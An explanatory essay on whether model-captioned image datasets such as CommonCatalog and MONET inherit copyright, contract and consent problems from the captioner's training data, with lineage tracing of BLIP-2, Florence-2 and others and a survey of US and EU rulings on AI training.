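# Does a dataset inherit the copyright and consent problems of the model that captioned it?

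## How captioners label images, and what could be inherited

Many image datasets used to train or test computer models pair each picture with a written description, and increasingly a model writes it. Such a model is called a captioner, and its descriptions are called synthetic captions. Developers usually train captioners on images and text from the open web, much of it copyrighted and collected without consent. A dataset made up entirely of openly licensed photographs can therefore include captions from a model trained on unlicensed data. People who build or buy such a dataset need to know whether they inherit the captioner's copyright and consent problems.

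A captioned dataset's lineage runs from the captioner's training data to the captioner, then to the dataset, and then to any model trained on the dataset. The first two are upstream and the last two are downstream.

### Why image generators need captions

Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion learn from hundreds of millions of image-text pairs, each consisting of a picture and its description. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture, and the model learns to remove it using the noisy picture and its caption. After enough training, the model can generate a new picture from pure noise and a user's prompt. What it has learned is stored as a set of numbers, called weights, which its makers save and distribute. The captions allow the model to link words to shapes and colours in those weights. Without captions, it could still learn what pictures look like, but not how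 to match them to a prompt.

The easiest source of image-text pairs is alt text, the short description that a web page shows when an image cannot load. The organisation LAION built its datasets from alt text, and *LAION-400M* (2021) describes the process. LAION collected every image tag with alt text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than five kilobytes of image. It then used OpenAI's CLIP model to score how well each text matched its image, and discarded pairs that scored below 0.3. That left 413 million pairs. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes a successor built with nearly the same procedure. A subset of that dataset, LAION-2B, has about two billion pairs and was used to train Stable Diffusion.

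People write alt text to sell or file things, and seldom to describe the image. *Stretching Each Dollar* (2024) compares some web captions with synthetic ones for the same images. The web caption "Blood Donor Cats" becomes "A cat with a white nose and white whiskers is looking up", and an advertisement for police auctions becomes a description of a toy police car in a grassy field. An image generator can learn far more from the synthetic captions. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) cite several studies in which richer captions significantly improved image generators, so they used about 79% of the roughly 175,000 GPU-hours that went into *MONET*, their dataset of 103.8 million pairs, to rewrite the captions.

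### Licensed photographs, unusable text

Openly licensed photographs are worse off than the web at large. The largest collection is on Flickr, a photo-sharing site where users can attach a Creative Commons licence, a standard licence that lets anyone reuse a work on stated conditions. *YFCC100M* (2015) gathered about 99.2 million of these photographs, uploaded between 2004 and 2014, and *Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset* (2015) reports that 578,268 people posted them.

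Most of those people typed nothing useful. Only about 31% of the photographs that CommonCatalog draws on have any accompanying text, and the supplement to *CommonCanvas* lists the most common captions in the collection. The top one is "OLYMPUS DIGITAL CAMERA", which the camera inserts by default and which appears 184,889 times. A similar Sony default appears 123,128 times, and a lone full stop appears 43,227 times. OpenAI once filtered the collection for photographs with a usable title or description, and the supplement counts about 10 million of those with licences that CommonCatalog accepts, or about 15% of the images in CommonCatalog. *Field Studies with Multimedia Big Data* (2017) had already warned researchers to plan for missing, wrong and ambiguous annotations.

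Paying people to describe the rest would cost too much at this scale. Hence the captioner.

### BLIP-2, CommonCatalog and CommonCanvas

In the best-documented case, CommonCatalog, Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues (*CommonCanvas*, 2023) used a captioner to label tens of millions of Creative Commons photographs. They wanted to find out whether a good image generator could be trained without LAION's images, many of which are of unknown origin. LAION releases its datasets, which are lists of image addresses with alt text, under the permissive MIT licence, but Gokaslan and colleagues note experts' doubts that this licence can authorise training on images and captions with copyrights of their own. Several lawsuits over such training were pending, and no US court had definitively ruled. Because many addresses had gone dead, the team could reach only about 1.1 billion of LAION-2B's examples, and an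 attacker can replace what a dead address once showed. LAION had also withdrawn the datasets because they contained child sexual abuse material, though it has since issued a revised version. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis with a chapter on the project, explains the copyright motive in terms of memorisation, which occurs when a model retains training material closely enough to reproduce it. A generator trained only on public-domain or licensed pictures has no unlicensed ones to memorise.

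The team used the identifiers in YFCC100M to download the photographs from Flickr again at high resolution. They excluded about 30.6 million whose licences forbid derivative works, because it was unsettled whether training a model on an image creates a derivative work. That left 67,015,331 images, of which 26,232,417 also allow commercial use. (The paper's closing discussion swaps these two figures.) The public release is smaller. Its download page, Hugging Face's *CommonCatalog* (2024), lists about 57 million images under the accepted licences and about 22.5 million open to commercial use.

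| Licence | Images in the paper | Images on Hugging Face | Commercial use | Used to train CommonCanvas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC BY (credit the author) | 16,962,338 | 14.6M | yes | yes |
| CC BY-SA (and share adaptations alike) | 9,270,079 | 7.89M | yes | yes |
| CC BY-NC (non-commercial) | 12,468,229 | 10.5M | no | yes |
| CC BY-NC-SA | 28,314,685 | 24M | no | yes |
| CC BY-ND (no derivatives) | 4,827,970 | 3.95M | yes | no |
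| CC BY-NC-ND | 25,790,117 | 21.5M | no | no |

The team chose BLIP-2, a captioner from Salesforce Research, to write the captions. It has three parts (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023, *BLIP-2*). An image encoder turns the picture into a large grid of numbers, with 257 rows of 1,024 in one version. A smaller network, the Q-Former, condenses the grid to 32 rows of 768, keeping what is most useful for producing text. A language model then takes those rows as the start of a passage and continues it in words. Li and colleagues used an existing encoder and language model and trained only the Q-Former, on 129 million images, 115 million of them from LAION-400M.

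The CommonCanvas team avoided LAION's pictures but openly acknowledges labelling its own with a model trained mostly on LAION's pictures. Captioning all the photographs took about 1,120 GPU-hours and produced the image-caption pairs called CommonCatalog. The team used these pairs to train CommonCanvas, a family of image generators, and human raters judged the largest about as good as Stable Diffusion 2. The team calls the method telephoning, after the party game, because a short caption loses most of the picture it came from, and it bases much of its copyright argument on that loss. CommonCanvas also depends on LAION because it processes prompts with OpenCLIP, a text encoder that its developers trained on LAION data.

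Apart from any instruction from the operator, the words of a synthetic caption can come from only two sources, the picture and the captioner's weights. "A dog on a beach" needs both, since the dog is in the picture and the word for it is in the weights. The supplement to *CommonCanvas* includes a BLIP-2 caption that names Elsa from the film *Frozen* and another that repeats "pikachu" ten times. Unless such a name is written in the picture, the captioner can supply it only from what it learned in training. Any content that a caption inherits from the captioner must come through its weights in this way.

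Captioning image datasets with models has become common. Open Future's *PD12M* (2024) reports the release of 12.4 million public-domain and CC0 images with synthetic captions. In *GPIC*, Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues (2026) used the open model Qwen3-VL-4B to caption about 100 million permissively licensed images from Flickr and Wikimedia. They say a good benchmark dataset should have a permissive licence for its annotations as well as its images. Aubin and colleagues added 11.0 million CommonCatalog images to MONET and recaptioned them with four other models, so the same photograph may now have captions from five different sources.

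### The law in outline

Copyright gives authors exclusive rights over their works, and the most relevant one here is reproduction, the right to make copies. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), to win an infringement case in the United States, a plaintiff must own a valid copyright and show that the defendant copied original elements of the work. The Office says that assembling a training set of copyrighted works clearly involves reproduction, because developers download the works and then copy them again between machines and formats. Whoever collected LAION-400M's images to train a captioner made copies and needs a licence or a defence for them, but that doesn't by itself mean the captioner's sentences are copies of anything.

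Copyright covers only expression, the particular form of a work. The US statute (*17 U.S.C. § 102*, as reproduced by FindLaw) excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", and facts are not protected either. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) illustrates the distinction with a portrait photograph that Stable Diffusion had memorised. The photographer's copyright does not cover the shape of the sitter's face or her hairstyle, but it may cover the lighting and framing. A caption such as "a woman with short hair" therefore uses only unprotected elements of the photograph.

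The test for unlawful resemblance is substantial similarity, which is roughly whether an ordinary observer would consider two works the same in overall appeal after the court has filtered out the unprotected parts. Courts compare one work at a time, so an output that draws a little on each of a billion works but resembles none of them infringes none, as Lee and colleagues note. (Cooper is also an author of CommonCanvas, which relies on this analysis.) They also cite a precedent that complicates this, *Micro Star v. FormGen*, in which a court held that fan-made levels for a video game infringed because they told new stories about its hero, even though the files contained none of the game's artwork. The ruling could be read broadly, to cover things that merely refer to a protected work, or narrowly, to still require a similar result on the screen.

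If there was copying, a US defendant can plead fair use but bears the burden of proving it. Courts weigh four statutory factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the work. The European Union has no such general defence, but its 2019 copyright directive has a text-and-data-mining exception, which allows copying for automated analysis of works the user can lawfully access. Commercial users may rely on it only if the rightsholder has not opted out, but an opt-out does not bind research organisations or cultural heritage institutions doing scientific research.

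The licensed photograph raises a separate copyright question. The U.S. Copyright Office cites CommonCanvas as an example of developers who augment existing works while preparing data, which may implicate the right to make derivative works. That concerns the Flickr photographer, whose licence in CommonCatalog permits adaptation if the user gives credit. The photographer's licence cannot waive the rights of the other people whose works were used to train BLIP-2.

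### Permission is not consent

A Creative Commons licence is permission from the copyright holder, normally the photographer. Consent is wider than copyright permission. A child in a Flickr photo of a birthday party holds no copyright in the picture and agreed to nothing. The photographer who chose the licence in 2008 may not have been thinking of image generators either. Open Future (2023), a European think tank that examined the reuse of openly licensed photographs in AI datasets, lists privacy and unintended uses among the challenges now facing open licensing, and describes a "governance vacuum" around uses that nobody expected.

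Training can also be lawful without consent. If training BLIP-2 was fair use, its makers needed no permission from the people whose pictures LAION had listed, but those people might still have refused if asked. A dataset's licence field doesn't show whether the captioner's training was lawful or whether those people consented. It records the permissions for the images, and perhaps for the captions, as the dataset's builder understands them.

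### Four questions about inheritance

"Is the dataset clean?" runs together four questions that call for different evidence.

- Does content pass into the captions? Experiments can answer this, by comparing what a captioner writes with what its makers trained it on.
- Does legal liability pass, even if no content does? The word for a defect that travels without any copying is taint, and whether the law recognises it here is a matter for statutes and courts.
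- Do contract terms pass? The answer lies in the captioner's licence or terms of service, and in who agreed to them.
- Does the moral objection pass? That depends on what was wrong with the upstream use, if anything was, and on what people who benefit from a wrong owe to those who suffered it.

If a captioner accurately labels a CC BY photograph "a brown dog carrying a red ball along a beach", the caption passes on no protected content from the captioner's training data. It describes visible facts in words anyone might choose, and copyright often does not protect so short a phrase, even if the identical phrase appears in LAION-400M. If the captioner instead reproduced a paragraph of a photo agency's descriptive prose word for word, the caption could well contain protected expression, even if every step of the captioner's training was lawful. Deleting that caption would remove the copied prose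 from the dataset.

Liability is harder to judge from the example of the dog on the beach. Suppose a court holds that the captioner's makers infringed copyright when they copied their training images. The dataset's builder made none of those copies, and the U.S. Copyright Office says that different uses in the development of an AI system need separate consideration, which helps the builder. But Lee and colleagues observe that whether an output is fair use can depend on how the training data was assembled. The main question is whether a court would treat the builder's use of the captioner as a new act or as a continuation of the original copying.

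Whether using a caption breaches a contract depends on who or what wrote it and what the user agreed to, and the caption's text shows neither. If the captioner is a commercial service whose customers agree not to train competing models on its output, a customer who builds a dataset and uses the caption for that purpose breaches the agreement. Someone who later downloads the dataset may never have agreed to those terms. If a volunteer had written the same caption, the terms would not apply.

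The photographer and the builder in this example could accept every legal answer above and still disagree about the moral objection. Suppose a photographer's pictures of dogs were among the captioner's training images. She may hold that the builder profits from work that others took without asking. Editing the caption wouldn't resolve her complaint, because she objects to how the captioner was made. The builder can reply that she loses nothing from the caption and never had the right to withhold a description of someone else's dog.

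## Tracing the captioner's training data, components and terms of use

How far any of these objections reaches depends on facts about the captioner: what its makers trained it on, and what its users agreed to. Those facts are usually scattered over several papers, model cards and licences. Few captioners are a single model with a single training set, so a trace has to branch. It goes roughly like this:

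1. Name the captioner and its exact version.
2. List its parts. Most captioners have an image encoder, a language model and a network that connects them, and different teams may have trained each one.
3. Find each part's training data, including the data behind any weights it started from.
4. Look for other models that wrote, ranked or filtered that data, and trace those in the same way.
5. End a branch when it reaches data that people labelled by hand, a model already on the list, or something nobody has published. Write down which.

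### BLIP-2, part by part

The exact captioner used for CommonCatalog is hard to identify. Gokaslan and colleagues call it "BLIP-2 OPT2.5B" in the text and "BLIP2-OPT-2.7B" beside an example caption. Li and colleagues report results for BLIP-2 with two sizes of OPT, Meta's family of language models: 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. "2.5B" is therefore probably a mistake. But Li and colleagues combined the 2.7B model with two image encoders, OpenAI's CLIP and the later EVA-CLIP, and Gokaslan and colleagues don't record which one they used.

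BLIP-2 uses its image encoder and language model unchanged, so it keeps whatever they had already learned. If the encoder is CLIP, its training data can't be traced much further, because Gokaslan and colleagues describe the exact training set as unknown and probably scraped from the web. The language model learned from text alone, but it produces the words in the captions. If a caption repeated someone's sentence, that sentence could have come from either LAION's alt text or OPT's training text, and a search limited to image datasets would miss the latter.

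The connecting network, the Q-Former, has the clearest record. It started from the weights of BERT, an older language model. Its training images came from LAION-400M, COCO, Visual Genome, SBU and two versions of Conceptual Captions, a Google collection of web images with alt text. Models generated much of the accompanying text. An earlier captioner, BLIP, produced ten captions for each web image, CLIP ranked them alongside the original alt text, and the team kept the top two. BLIP was trained on the same images, but CLIP was trained on data from outside these collections. LAION had also used CLIP to select the pairs in LAION-400M.

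A gap like CLIP's leaves open whether OpenAI used unlicensed images, so a builder can't truthfully tell a customer that every upstream work was licensed. This changes little for BLIP-2, whose training data already includes scraped images from LAION. But if all of a captioner's known training data was licensed, one part of unknown origin would prevent the builder from making that claim.

### Florence-2 and its borrowed labels

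A builder who switches from BLIP-2 to Florence-2, a smaller captioner from Microsoft, is still using a model trained partly on LAION. *Florence-2* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a training set of 126 million images from five sources: ImageNet-22k, Objects365, Open Images, Conceptual Captions and a filtered part of LAION. The model's image encoder started from the weights of UniCL and its language network from those of BART, so both of these earlier models need to be traced too.

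The labels are harder to trace than the images. There are 5.4 billion of them, and people wrote only a small share. Other models and cloud services supplied the first round. Microsoft's Azure service read any text in the pictures, an object detector drew boxes around objects, and a preliminary captioner, trained on public caption datasets, wrote short descriptions. The team filtered these labels, trained a model on them, used that model to improve the labels on the same images, and trained again.

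For longer descriptions, the team gave the short captions and object labels to large language models or large multimodal models, which can take images as well as text. Running these on every image would have cost too much, so the team used them to write a small set of detailed captions, fine-tuned its captioner on that set, and had the captioner write the rest. Xiao and colleagues don't name the large models in their account of this step. If any of those models was a commercial service, its terms may have restricted what the team could train on its answers, but readers can't check this from the paper.

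### Captioners that learned from captioners

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Awadalla, Xue and colleagues (2024) used it to build KALE, a dataset of 218 million web images with long captions. For the first 100 million, a large captioner called CogVLM described each picture, and the language model Mistral rewrote the description to include facts from the image's alt text. To save compute, the team then trained a much smaller captioner on the results and used it to label the other 118 million images. They built this second captioner from an existing language model, Qwen, and an existing image encoder, so its captions depend on at least four earlier models. The developers of xGen-mm, another vision-language model, have in turn used KALE to improve their own captions.

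KALE's captioners also received the alt text as input, so a caption can copy someone else's sentence straight from the prompt. A BLIP-2 caption can repeat a sentence from the training data only if the model has memorised it. One caption that Awadalla and colleagues print refers to a job at the bank Crédit Agricole "as indicated in Sentence 1", the label for the alt text in Mistral's instructions. The team removed sentences with telltale phrases such as "sentence structure", which gets rid of the leaked instructions but not the copied alt text.

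Singla, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *From Pixels to Prose*, used a closed model, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision, to caption more than 16 million web images for a dataset called PixelProse. They too sometimes put the alt text in the prompt, so that Gemini would write "Taj Mahal" instead of "White Marble Mausoleum". Google provides Gemini as a service and has not published a list of its training data, so nobody outside the company can trace the captions further back than the model. The dataset's builder can still record the model's name, the prompts, the dates and the terms in force at the time.

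Open weights are of limited help in tracing a captioner's training data. Chandrasegaran and colleagues chose the open model Qwen3-VL-4B for GPIC because closed models were too expensive to run on 100 million images. They published their prompts and kept a licence and an attribution line for every photograph. Anyone can download the same captioner and reproduce the captions, but they still won't know what Qwen's makers trained it on. GPIC's captions are therefore much less well documented than its images.

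Aubin and colleagues captioned MONET with Florence-2, InternVL3-8B, ShareGPT4V-7B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and each captioner needs to be traced separately. ShareGPT4V-7B was trained on a dataset of about 1.2 million captions. Aubin and colleagues attribute these captions to OpenAI's GPT-4V, while Singla and colleagues list the dataset's captioning model as "multiple". On either account, MONET probably depends indirectly on OpenAI's model, and it depends directly on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

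Several captioners were used because relying on one ties a generator to that captioner's way of writing. In a test on ImageNet, a generator that Aubin and colleagues trained on a mix of four captioners followed varied prompts better than generators trained on one, though its score for image realism was slightly worse than any of theirs. Each added captioner also has its own training data, components and terms of use to trace.

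MONET's images come with up to five captions each, according to the launch post by Aubin and colleagues, so a user who objects to Gemini could train without Gemini's captions. But some of the images may themselves derive from those captions. About 13.8 million of MONET's images are synthetic, and the team took some of the prompts for them from its own new captions, which another language model then expanded.

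### Upstream models that write no captions

A search for the captioner alone misses several other pretrained models that can shape a dataset or an image generator.

| Route | What it leaves in the finished generator | In CommonCanvas |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP filtering | A choice of images or captions | None described for its own images, though CLIP helped choose BLIP-2's training captions |
| Aesthetic scoring | A choice of images | None described |
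| Pretrained text encoder | Weights | OpenCLIP, which its developers trained on LAION |
| Pretrained image autoencoder | Weights | From Stable Diffusion 2, or from Stable Diffusion XL in the large model |

Filtering and editing can add several models to a caption's lineage, as LAION's own synthetic captions show. In *LAION COCO*, Schuhmann, Köpf and colleagues (2022) used BLIP to write 40 captions for each of 600 million images. One version of CLIP selected the best five, another selected one of those, and a small language model called T0 corrected its grammar. Describing the dataset as "captioned with BLIP" would leave out the three models that selected and edited the captions.

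An aesthetic scorer is a model that predicts how attractive an image is. Aubin and colleagues took images from LAION and COYO, two collections of scraped images, and discarded any that scored below 5.0 or were too small, which left about 91 million of roughly 2.8 billion. The scorer adds no words or pixels to MONET, so it is hard to see how protected expression could pass through it, but it affected which photographs the next model would learn from. Gokaslan and colleagues selected their images by licence and describe no aesthetic filter.

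The text encoder and the autoencoder are more serious omissions because both become parts of the new generator. The text encoder turns the user's prompt into numbers that guide the picture. The autoencoder shrinks each training image, here by a factor of eight in height and width, and the generator learns to produce images in that compressed form. The autoencoder then expands the generator's output into a full picture, so every CommonCanvas picture passes through a component that came from Stable Diffusion. Gokaslan and colleagues note that Stability AI trained the Stable Diffusion models on subsets of LAION-5B, but the autoencoder is a separate network and would have to be traced separately.

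A builder could pay people to write new captions for all of CommonCatalog, retrain CommonCanvas on them, and still distribute weights trained on LAION's images, because CommonCanvas uses OpenCLIP's encoder. Gokaslan and colleagues chose it for a fair comparison with Stable Diffusion 2, which uses the same encoder.

Someone who reads only the download page would not learn of this link to LAION. The CommonCanvas model card describes the models as "trained exclusively on subsets of the CommonCatalog Dataset" and presents that dataset as one of known provenance. It names BLIP-2 as the captioner but doesn't mention the text encoder's training data. The released files also differ from the paper. Gokaslan and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2's single text encoder in their large model, but the file list for the XL model has folders for two text encoders, so tracing only the components described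 in the paper would not fully cover the download.

In *Opt-In Art* (2024), researchers tried harder to keep such components out. To build an image generator with no knowledge of art, they trained it on photographs, after removing any whose captions mentioned art or that CLIP matched to art-related terms. Before filtering, 315 images in a sample of 10,000 contained artwork, and afterwards 72 did. They chose BERT as the text encoder because it had learned from text and had no visual knowledge of art. But the captions came from LLaVA, a vision-language model, and both LLaVA and CLIP had very probably learned from pictures of artworks. The choice of BERT is still defensible, because the finished generator contains neither model's weights, whereas it would have contained CLIP's if CLIP had been the text encoder.

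Pretrained components can enter the dataset itself. In the Hugging Face thread *Hi*, the user huu-ontocord asked whether a repository held Florence-2 captions for CommonCatalog's CC BY images. According to the reply, the captions came from a different model, moondream2, and the repository also held images compressed with Stable Diffusion XL's autoencoder and numerical summaries from the SigLIP model. MONET also includes images compressed with the autoencoder of another generator, SANA. Anyone who trains on the compressed images also relies on the autoencoder that produced them.

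### Whom contract terms bind

Copyright and contract restrict captions in different ways, so a captioner can raise problems under one but not the other. The terms for an open-weight captioner are in the model's licence. Apache 2.0, for example, allows training on a model's outputs, which is partly why Aubin and colleagues chose generators with that licence for MONET's synthetic images. Other licences may limit commercial use of outputs. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Synthetic Data as a Deal Asset* (2026), a guide for companies buying AI businesses, advises buyers to check for such limits.

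According to Mayer Brown, the terms of many commercial services restrict customers from training competing models on the outputs. The firm warns that this could make a synthetic dataset unusable for its intended purpose. Whether a customer breaches such a term depends largely on what counts as competing. When a customer trains an image generator on a provider's captions, the provider has a better case if it also sells an image generator than if it sells only text services.

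If a company captions licensed photographs with such a service and publishes the result under Apache 2.0, the provider can sue the company or close its account, but someone who downloads the captions has agreed only to Apache 2.0. Copyright in the captions would let the provider sue that person too. But US copyright law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025, and Mayer Brown concludes that purely machine-written data is not copyrightable under US law. The provider can therefore probably enforce its ban only against its customer, at least in the United States.

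Some downloaders are less safe than this suggests. Many will have accounts with the same provider, and its terms may be broad enough to cover outputs obtained from someone else. The builder may also have required everyone to accept the restriction before downloading. A company that buys the builder will usually take on its liability for the breach, which is why Mayer Brown recommends that sellers guarantee their compliance with model terms. The Apache label on the dataset doesn't protect the builder, because the builder can't waive the provider's contractual rights.

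MONET involves both situations. Jasper Research used Gemini to make some of the captions, so Google's terms at the time applied to it directly. It also used ShareGPT4V-7B, which the ShareGPT4V team had trained on captions from OpenAI's model. If that training broke OpenAI's terms, the ShareGPT4V team was in breach, not Jasper Research, unless Jasper had itself agreed to similar terms. The launch post describes MONET as free for commercial use under Apache 2.0, but a cautious user would check Google's terms before relying on that for the Gemini captions.

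Contracts can also protect a builder, because some providers promise to cover a customer's losses if a third party claims that an output infringes its rights. Mayer Brown notes that these promises usually require the customer to use an approved version of the model and keep its safety filters on, and that they may cover outputs shown to end users but not captions used for training. Someone who only downloads the dataset has no contract with the provider, so they can't claim on the promise.

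### What licence labels are worth

Audits give little reason to rely on the licence labels attached to datasets and models, though doing so would save a lot of work.

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) worked with legal experts to trace popular datasets to their original sources, creators and licences. More than 70% of the datasets had "unspecified" licences on GitHub and Hugging Face. Of the Hugging Face licthe researchers analysed, 66% were in a different category of permitted use from the one the dataset's author had chosen, often a more permissive one. The researchers' own checks cut the unspecified share to 30%, so many of the gaps came from poor record-keeping and could be filled by looking.

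Licence labels can also change as datasets are used to train models and models are built into applications. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) compares the licences at each stage. Permissive licences were kept from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, while each category of licence with heavier obligations was kept in fewer than 7%. For instance, a dataset under CC BY-SA might be used to train a model released under an MIT licence. Such a change is not necessarily a violation, because it is unsettled whether a model counts as an adaptation of its training data. But a permissive licence on a finished product is weak evidence that everything upstream was permissive too.

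Even a correct permissive label may not be enough, since licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 require people to pass on certain texts and notices. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) maps 124,278 chains from 3,338 datasets through 6,664 models to 28,516 applications on GitHub. In 28,724 chains (about 23%), the dataset, model and application all had permissive labels, and the audit checked whether they also included the required files.

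Both 2026 audits follow chains from a dataset to a model to an application. Captioning goes from a model to a dataset, so such a chain would not include BLIP-2's contribution to CommonCatalog. The training-dataset field on Hugging Face's model pages has the same limitation. For its XL model, which has a share-alike licence, CommonCanvas fills in the field properly, listing the CC BY and CC BY-SA parts of CommonCatalog. The list does not include LAION, although BLIP-2 and OpenCLIP both depend on it.

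## Deciding whether the captioner was lawfully trained and whether its weights are a copy

Finding LAION in a captioner's lineage shows that its makers copied other people's images, but not that they broke the law. If the training was lawful, the captioned dataset may have no copyright violation to inherit. Separately, if the weights contain copies of protected works, everyone who downloads them copies those works again, so a dataset builder could infringe just by downloading the captioner.

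The leading cases concern chatbots, music and image generators, so a builder has to reason from those to captioners.

### Two American rulings on training

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books used to train Anthropic's Claude models. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, held that the training was fair use, because Anthropic used the books to build a tool that writes new text and the authors did not allege that Claude had given users any infringing text. He also held that scanning print books Anthropic had bought was fair use, but that downloading more than seven million books from pirate sites to keep in a permanent library was not, regardless of how the company later used them. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion (Mills, 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*), so an appeals court is unlikely to review Alsup's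 reasoning.

Two days after that ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors challenged the training of Meta's Llama models. Meta had also taken books from pirate libraries, but Chhabria judged the downloads by their purpose, which was training, rather than as a separate wrong. He said the source could still count against Meta if, for example, its downloads had helped the pirate libraries operate. He ruled that training on these authors' books was fair use and left for later a claim that Meta had also distributed books while downloading them.

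The judges disagreed more sharply about market harm. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* argued that Claude would flood the market with competing books. Alsup rejected this, comparing it to a complaint that schools teach children to write well. Chhabria thought the comparison was wrong, because a schoolchild can't produce competing books in the quantities that a model can. He thought that such flooding, which he called market dilution, would often defeat a fair use defence, even if no output resembled any particular book. Meta won its case because the plaintiffs had offered almost no evidence of dilution.

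The Copyright Office had published its report on training a month earlier, and its view of dilution is close to Chhabria's. The Office also says that knowingly training on pirated works counts against the developer without deciding the case. It disagrees with both judges on licensing. They held that authors cannot claim lost licence fees for training itself, because that would assume the authors had a right to those fees. The Office would count the loss wherever a market for training licences exists or is likely to develop. The report is advisory, so courts may ignore it.

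Appeals courts have so far given only indirect guidance. The Third Circuit ruled against the defunct startup Ross Intelligence over its use of Westlaw's legal content, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case.

The piracy ruling in *Bartz* fits BLIP-2 poorly. LAION-400M's addresses came from a crawl of public web pages, so BLIP-2's makers did not need a pirate library to obtain the pictures. Some of those pages had no doubt posted photographs without permission, but a developer working from 400 million addresses could hardly know which. The use of the training text is a little harder to defend. Meta's paper on OPT, the language model in the BLIP-2 version used for CommonCatalog, lists BookCorpus among the model's training sources, and the Q-Former started from BERT, which was also trained on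 BookCorpus. BookCorpus holds thousands of self-published novels that researchers scraped from the site Smashwords. The novelists had let people download them free, which makes Smashwords very different from a pirate site, but offering a free download does not give permission to copy a book for any purpose.

### Why a captioner may be easier to defend

A captioner's output can't replace the photographs it was trained on in the way an image generator's pictures can. Someone who needs a picture of a lighthouse for a brochure can't use the words "a white lighthouse on a rocky coast" instead. This helps a fair use defense on the fourth factor, the effect on the market, and it removes most of Chhabria's dilution argument, because large numbers of captions do not lower the price of photographs.

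The first factor, purpose and character, also looks better. Photographers make pictures for people to look at, while a captioner's developers use them to teach a model which words fit which shapes. A fairly close American precedent is *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), in which a federal appeals court held that Google could copy whole photographs as thumbnails for an image search engine, because the copies helped people find pictures and did not replace them. The Copyright Office similarly places training at the favourable end of the scale when the developer confines the model to a task that doesn't substitute for the works, such as content moderation. Describing pictures is arguably another such task.

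One reply from a photographer's lawyer would be that CommonCatalog's builders used the captions to train an image generator, and image generators do compete with photographers. This argument has some force, but less against BLIP-2's makers, who released a general research model that also answers questions about pictures and didn't control what others did with it. It would be much stronger against a company that trains a captioner specifically to label data for its own image generator, as OpenAI did for DALL-E 3. A court might well treat training the captioner and training the generator as one project and count the generator's market harm against the company.

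Another reply is that somebody wrote the alt text paired with each LAION image. Photo agencies pay people to write descriptions, and a captioner competes with those writers. Most alt text is too short or too plain for copyright to protect, so this is a problem only for the minority of longer descriptions.

Agencies such as Shutterstock license images with descriptions to AI developers, so a developer who takes the same material from the web avoids a fee that others pay. Those lost fees don't count under the reasoning in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, but they do under the Copyright Office's reasoning, where they count against a captioner as much as against an image generator because both need the same pairs of images and descriptions.

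The argument from purpose also gets weaker as captioners get more general. BLIP-2 does little except describe pictures and answer questions about them. Gemini and Qwen3-VL, which labelled parts of newer datasets, are general models that also write stories, articles and code. A court judging the training of such a model would look at everything the model does, so a builder who uses it only for captions can't rely on that use being narrow. For these captioners the fair use question is the same as for any other chatbot, and the answer may depend on whether a judge follows Alsup or Chhabria.

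A specialised captioner therefore has a better fair use defence than an image generator trained on the same pairs. But no American court has confirmed this for captioners, so a dataset builder should present it as a legal assessment, not a fact about the dataset.

### LAION in the Hamburg courts

European courts ask whether the text-and-data-mining exception covers the copying, and a German photographer has already tested this on LAION itself.

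Robert Kneschke found one of his photographs listed in LAION-5B. LAION had downloaded a preview of it from a stock agency's website, used software to check that the picture matched its description, and recorded the address and the text. The agency's terms of use forbade automated downloading. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under the exception for scientific research. LAION is a non-profit that publishes its datasets free, and the court applied the exception even though companies also use them.

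The Hamburg appeal court upheld the result in December 2025 and also held that the general exception, which commercial users can rely on too, covered LAION's copying. The agency's objection didn't count as an opt-out because it was in ordinary prose, and the court was not persuaded that software in 2021 could reliably have read it as one. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

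*Kneschke v. LAION* helps anyone whose captioner learned from LAION, but only to a limited extent, because the case concerns the copy that LAION made to compile its list. LAION distributes the addresses of images, so anyone who trains a captioner on them has to download the pictures and make their own copies. Salesforce, whose researchers made BLIP-2, is a company and would have trouble claiming the research exception. It could claim the general exception if no valid opt-out applied when the images were downloaded. The ruling and both exceptions matter only if the images were copied in the European Union, since copyright law is territorial and American law governs copying in America.

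### Like Company and the EU Court of Justice

*Like Company v. Google* is the first generative AI case before the EU's highest court, whose adviser published an opinion on 3 November 2026. A Hungarian company that runs news portals says that Google trained its Gemini models on its articles and repeated them in the chatbot's answers. Its example is an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The company relies on a special right that EU law gives press publishers and does not claim copyright in the articles (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*).

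In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advises the court not to answer the questions about training. He considers them hypothetical because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on these articles, and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use the publishers' right covers. For completeness, he adds that the text-and-data-mining exception generally permits training on protected works.

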